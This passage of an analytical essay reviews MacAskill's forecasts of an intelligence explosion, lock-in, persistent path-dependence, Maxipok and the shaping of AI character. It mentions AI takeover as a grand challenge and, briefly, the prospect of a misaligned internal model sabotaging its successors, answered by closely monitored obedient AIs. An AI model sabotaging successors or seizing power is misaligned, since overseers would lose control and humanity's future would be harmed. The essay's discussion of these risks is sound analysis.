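MacAskill's timelines can be checked most directly against those of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. MacAskill's three to five years ran from 2028 to 2030, so both milestones may come before even the early end of his range.

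Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is an early sign of the feedback that an intelligence explosion requires. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will speed up the rest of science, which a century of progress in a decade depends on.

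The group's record also tests MacAskill's praise for the inside view. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of their scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Less than three months later, METR's estimate surprised them, because even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They had first predicted progress that was too fast and then progress that was too slow, so "consistently" is too generous a word for this kind of forecasting. But their errors were about the speed of rapid change, and someone who expected no rapid change would have done worse.

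MacAskill and Moorhouse expected mathematics to be one of the fields that sped up most, since it needs no laboratory, and MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI looked set to become extremely good at it. But success in mathematics would be weak evidence for a century of progress in a decade, because the objection about experiments applies least there and because MacAskill thought that knowing all of mathematics might change the world less than the invention of the atomic bomb did.

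### Problems that later AI cannot solve for us

Rapid progress is dangerous partly because people do not make decisions any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technology of 1925 to 2025 arriving in ten years. The United States would have dropped the first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

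"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" calls a development in such a period a "grand challenge" if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference between painless extinction now and a civilisation of perfectly moral, cooperative people. This definition covers much more than existential risk. Besides an AI takeover, the paper lists a coup by a small group with an automated army, competition for resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and the locking in of particular values. It also lists new weapons, such as drones the size of insects, so small that one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Some grand challenges are opportunities, such as sharing the wealth that AI creates.

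Many people who expect superintelligence think the only problem that needs attention in advance is alignment, which means making AI do what people intend. They reason that if alignment fails, nothing else will matter, and if it succeeds, AI can deal with everything else. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" accepts this reasoning for some problems. There is little point in spending years searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. But a group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country before anyone has built superintelligence, and it would then control a superintelligence built later. Treaties and new institutions also take years to negotiate, and better advice from AI would not necessarily speed up the negotiations much.

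Other opportunities disappear once people know who has won. The United States and China could agree today that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting resources to a 20% chance of having them all, because the first 20% is worth far more to it than the rest. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign. Agreeing early helps only if the winner can be held to its promise, and "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" acknowledges that making such commitments credible would be very challenging.

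This reasoning also weakens MacAskill's own argument from growing knowledge, though "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" does not say so. In 2019 he recommended passing resources to later people because they would know more. A superintelligent adviser is an extreme case of a better-informed successor, but he now argues against leaving everything to it, since the best opportunities can disappear while knowledge grows.

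### From rapid progress to unusual influence

The paper supplies measured trends and a model whose assumptions a critic can change, as Trammell did. MacAskill had found this kind of evidence missing in 2019, and it is much harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. It supports a forecast of rapid technological progress, but the hinge claim also requires that resources spent directly can do more good now than at almost any later time.

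The main text of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* never makes that comparison or mentions the hinge of history. The test for a grand challenge doesn't compare one century with another, so any number of centuries could contain one. The authors say that society has faced such challenges before and would face more even without an intelligence explosion. They add in a footnote that the concept doesn't assume longtermism, since someone who cared only about the next few decades could also use it.

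They come closest to the hinge claim when they compare the present with the next few years. Machine-learning researchers, for example, can influence AI companies through their choice of employer, and they will lose most of that influence once AI automates their work. This gives them a good reason to act soon, but it does not show that they have more influence than people in 2300 or the distant future will have, which is the comparison MacAskill made in 2019.

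The forecast makes MacAskill's old estimate, a 0.1% to 1% chance that this is the most influential century, hard to defend. He and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century. If they are right, the overall chance can be 1% or less only if the chance given an explosion is below 2%. That is very low for an event that they think could decide who holds power on Earth and who owns other star systems. The old estimate already allowed for some broad reasons to think the present unusual, but not for a better-than-even chance of an explosion.

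MacAskill could still reply that the century is pivotal but not influential, and "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" gives that reply some support. The paper argues that decision-makers would have too little time to understand what was happening, and that probably no one in 1925 could have foreseen most of the challenges of the following century. It recommends modest preparations that should help in many possible futures, such as training officials to use AI advice and raising awareness of a possible explosion. How much influence people have now depends on whether such preparations would work, which a model of research effort cannot show.

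## August 2025 to December 2026: how this century could fix the long-run future

Preparing for an intelligence explosion matters to a longtermist only if the effects last. Many longtermists think that preventing extinction changes the future permanently, but that almost everything else we do will "wash out" over millions of years. MacAskill replied to them in the essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

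MacAskill began by arguing that extinction is less of a special case than it seems. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. That leaves roughly a one in four chance that the region stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it seems. Similarly, an AI that overthrew humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would be bad for the long run is already judging one civilisation better than another, so he sees no strong reason to refuse such judgments about, say, American or Chinese dominance.

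A consistent sceptic could accept all this and stop worrying about AI takeover too. MacAskill therefore also needed to show how outcomes short of extinction could last.

### What has to last

MacAskill uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that meet three conditions. The effect could easily have failed to happen if history had gone differently, it lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably changes the expected value of civilisation even in the very distant future. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an event can shape everything that follows without anyone being able to tell whether it makes things better or worse.

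The more familiar term is lock-in, and MacAskill takes his definition from "AGI and Lock-in" by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes having any real chance. In value lock-in, that feature is the values of those in power.

MacAskill thinks this is the best available definition of "lock-in" but finds the word misleading. It suggests a state that nobody can escape, whereas one of the central cases is a ruler who could change course and never does. It also suggests that things stay the same. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world after superintelligence, that could affect how good the future is, even though the US government might change dramatically over time. There is also no sharp line between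 lock-in and weaker lasting effects. The broader term, "persistent path-dependence", makes his position easier to defend, but evidence for it need not be evidence that values will freeze.

### A constitution with an AGI to enforce it

Rulers have never been able to control the distant future, because they die, their heirs disagree with them, and their institutions gradually change. MacAskill's main example of how someone could gain that control also comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. In it, a single country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution forever.

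The rulers first align an AGI to the constitution, so that it understands the text and aims to enforce it, and then give it the power to do so. The AGI might govern directly, or all military and police robots might obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI, and stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties. The rulers store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in several places so that no single disaster can destroy it. The AGIs doing the daily work keep learning and might drift, so the rulers reload the original from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AIs were aligned to.

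The last step is the most open to doubt. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post summarising later work by MacAskill, pointed out that an AGI would keep gathering evidence, and that new evidence can change what its concepts mean. An AGI told to protect persons, for example, would have to decide whether beings its makers never imagined are persons. Reloading the original AGI would not settle this, because it was also made without knowledge of those beings. The commenter added that rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, which over long periods could give a locked-in society chances to escape.

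This objection is stronger against the idea that values could freeze permanently than against MacAskill's broader claim. He counts rules for how values may change as part of the values that persist, so values can change a lot as long as the starting point affects where they end up. But if they change so much that nobody today can predict the direction, his third condition fails.

### Rulers who never die and subjects who never rebel

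Besides AGI, copies of a person's mind could carry values forward. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Longer biological lives could have a similar effect. People who did die could still choose the preferences of their successors, most of whom would probably be AIs. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to approve of him. Even without a dictator, a society that designed its children to share its moral outlook might lose new generations who see things differently, which MacAskill suspects are an important source of moral progress. People might also edit their own minds. A zealot could make his beliefs immune to evidence, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to do something similar.

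There would also be fewer shocks. New technology has often upset the powerful, but inventions will become rarer as a civilisation approaches the limit of what it can discover. Better forecasting would prevent many mistakes and natural disasters, and a single world power would have no foreign rivals.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, asked what would happen if several immortal powers with conflicting values fought each other. Natural selection might then keep values changing, much as Hanson had argued in 2022. MacAskill's answer in the essay is that defence might become permanently easier than attack. The distances between stars might give defenders a lasting advantage, unlike the temporary one that castles and trenches gave, so whoever claimed a star system first could keep it. He thinks this could start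 soon after an intelligence explosion, since the Sun probably produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. His answer depends on a guess about warfare between civilisations far more advanced than ours.

### Lock-in escape velocity

The decisive events could begin before any of these technologies exists. If the leaders of a world government can be confident of only ten years in power, they can use those years to secure twenty more, and the twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks reaching it is probably already possible. He suggests that the American founders may have done so. Liberal values have survived in the United States, in modified form, for over 250 years, and they might last far longer if the country wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions based on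 them.

The doubling works only if rulers also become much better at keeping power. If each extension had a 90% chance of success, a regime would have only about a 35% chance of completing ten in a row, which would take it past 20,000 years. For power to last indefinitely, the risk of losing it has to fall quickly towards zero. The argument therefore still depends on AGI-enforced institutions, immortality or a shortage of shocks to reduce that risk in time.

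MacAskill is more persuasive about motives. People have tried to entrench their power or beliefs throughout history, and staying in power helps people protect whatever they value. Giving up power could even look reckless, since fascists might take over later. After an intelligence explosion, rulers might also expect to enjoy power for an indefinite lifetime, with superintelligent advice on how to keep it.

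### How much this century might settle

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, with most of the fall coming from things other than extinction or AI takeover. He states this as his view and does not derive it in the main text. If *V* is the value of the future and *X* is everything that happens this century, the estimate can be written as:

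Var(E[*V* | *X*]) ÷ Var(*V*) ≈ 1/3

The numerator measures how much the century's events should change a well-informed person's expectation of *V*. The shares for all centuries cannot add up to more than one, so at most two other centuries could be expected to settle as much as ours.

MacAskill does not compare this figure of a third with his 2019 post, where he used an expected total of a million centuries. If each century settled an equal share of the future, ours would settle a millionth, and a third is more than 300,000 times that. An even split is cruder than his own reasoning, which gave earlier centuries more weight, but counting only the first tenth of them, as he did, still leaves a factor of more than 30,000.

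These numbers measure how pivotal the century is, whereas he used "influential" to mean how much good a unit of resources can do in it. For example, if the fate of civilisation depended on some fact about AI training that nobody could change, learning that fact would remove a great deal of variance, but nobody would have had any influence over the result.

### Beyond existential risk

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, drew out what lasting effects would mean for longtermists' priorities. Their target was Bostrom's rule of thumb "Maxipok", which tells altruists to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They split the effect of an action into two parts:

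change in expected value = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

*P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, *x* is the action, and *b* is a baseline in which the altruist wastes the money or time. In their example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% worse. If a future without this government is worth 100, the lower extinction risk adds 1 and the authoritarian control subtracts 5, but an altruist following Maxipok would still support the government.

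The rule would be safe if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, since there would be little to gain by improving a future that had avoided catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi reply that different groups may divide the universe and use their shares very differently, so the total value could fall almost anywhere in between. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. They would like to delay it through treaties that expire unless renewed or a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. They would also like to improve any lock-in that does occur by spreading power more widely and encouraging moral reflection beforehand.

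In the comments on *Against Maxipok*, one reader objected that Bostrom had offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which an occasional wrong answer does not refute. The reader also suspected that most harmful lock-ins would destroy more than 90% of the future's value and so already count as existential catastrophes. If that is right, Maxipok covers most of what MacAskill worries about, and the 5% loss in the example is unusual. Neither side has much evidence about how large such losses would be.

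Another reader thought that dividing the universe among a vast number of groups would support Maxipok, because their differences would average out and leave a total that nobody could easily shift. But averaging would not remove a bias that all the groups shared, such as a mistaken moral view common among the first settlers. A third reader doubted that the great powers could cooperate on this agenda. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but agreeing on which values to lock in would be much harder. This is a good reason to prefer the proposals for delay, which don't require agreement on values.

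### The character of AI

If AIs will one day enforce constitutions, the people who decide how AIs behave have unusual power. In an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that shaping the character of AI is like choosing the personality of the world's entire workforce, including the advisers of heads of state. A few people at a few companies now make most of these choices. In March 2026, Forethought published two articles on the subject by MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson.

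He thinks early choices could last partly because users get used to them. People accept that AIs refuse some requests because AIs have always done so. If people think of an AI as a tool like a hammer, they may be outraged when it starts to push back. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, MacAskill read many of the complaints and concluded that users missed its friendliness more than its flattery. This suggests that people can quickly become attached to an AI's character. It is much weaker evidence that today's choices will carry over to superintelligence, since companies replace their models so often.

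MacAskill would give AIs broad prosocial drives rather than have them promote a particular moral theory, so that they help someone with an ethical dilemma think it through instead of telling them that Kant was right. He also opposes aiming for a specific utopia, because that would lock in the errors in today's best guesses.

Wiblin objected that an AI with no aims of its own might be the safest kind, since it would have no reason to seek power. MacAskill called this a great argument but was not sure whether it works. He replied that models learn from text written by people with goals, so an AI without a goal may pick one up. He added that an AI that obeys every order might also take on the personality of someone who would do the same. He suggested a compromise in which companies use strictly obedient, closely monitored AIs internally, where a misaligned model could sabotage its successors,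 and offer the public AIs with more character. He conceded that commercial and government pressure lowers the value of work on AI character, but said customers have no strong preference about some matters, such as how an AI discusses ethics.

### Waiting for wiser successors

In 2019 MacAskill argued that altruists should generally pass their resources on to later people, who would know more. Lock-in sets a deadline for this, since wiser successors can do little once others have fixed the values that matter. But if AI does a century's research in a decade, five years of waiting might bring knowledge that would once have taken fifty, and much of it could arrive just before the deadline. Whether waiting makes sense then depends on whether that knowledge arrives before lock-in.

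MacAskill still favours waiting to spend philanthropic money, but for a much shorter time than before. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation about early-stage research, he and Davidson discussed the case for spending most of it during the intelligence explosion rather than before. The case is that investments might grow 10-fold to 100-fold and that AI workers would remove the difficulty of hiring good staff. They thought it was much weaker for small donors. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reported that MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thought the figure should be 30–50%.

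With a tenfold return, waiting does more good unless each dollar becomes less than a tenth as effective. Carol N argued that dollars might lose that much effectiveness because other donors hold AI shares too. A donor who could supply half of this year's philanthropic funding with $1 billion might later have $10 billion in a field that spends $1 trillion a year. If impact depends on a donor's share of the total, waiting is better only if philanthropy as a whole does more than fifty times as much good by then. Abundant AI labour might make that possible, but that is a large assumption.

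Investment returns are part of the reason to wait, so the advice to wait does not show that a dollar will do more good during the explosion than now. But the advice to stop waiting then marks a change from 2019, when MacAskill thought a longtermist would lose almost nothing by saving for two centuries. If he now thinks most of the money should be spent during the explosion, he must expect that to do more good than saving it for later generations, which is close to what he meant by an influential time. He has put the chance that an explosion begins within ten years at over one in three, so many people alive today may live through it. He has not ruled out later spending, however. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), he and his colleague Mia Taylor also discussed how donors might use money after superintelligence arrives.

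A commenter on Carol N's post quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought donors expecting an explosion soon should spend as fast as they can. He argued that by the time it comes, either humanity will have lost, or money will be plentiful and the best opportunities gone. Carol N traced the disagreement to MacAskill's belief that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value. Someone who believes this worries relatively less about survival and may see more clearly how to improve the future once the explosion is under way.

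That belief alone is not a reason to wait, because the chance to improve the future may also pass early. MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity implies that the point of no return could come before AGI, and in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* he had warned that some opportunities close before superintelligent help arrives. He also told Davidson he worried that the case for saving had a flaw, because learning to give away large sums well may take years of real-world practice that no amount of AI labour could shorten.
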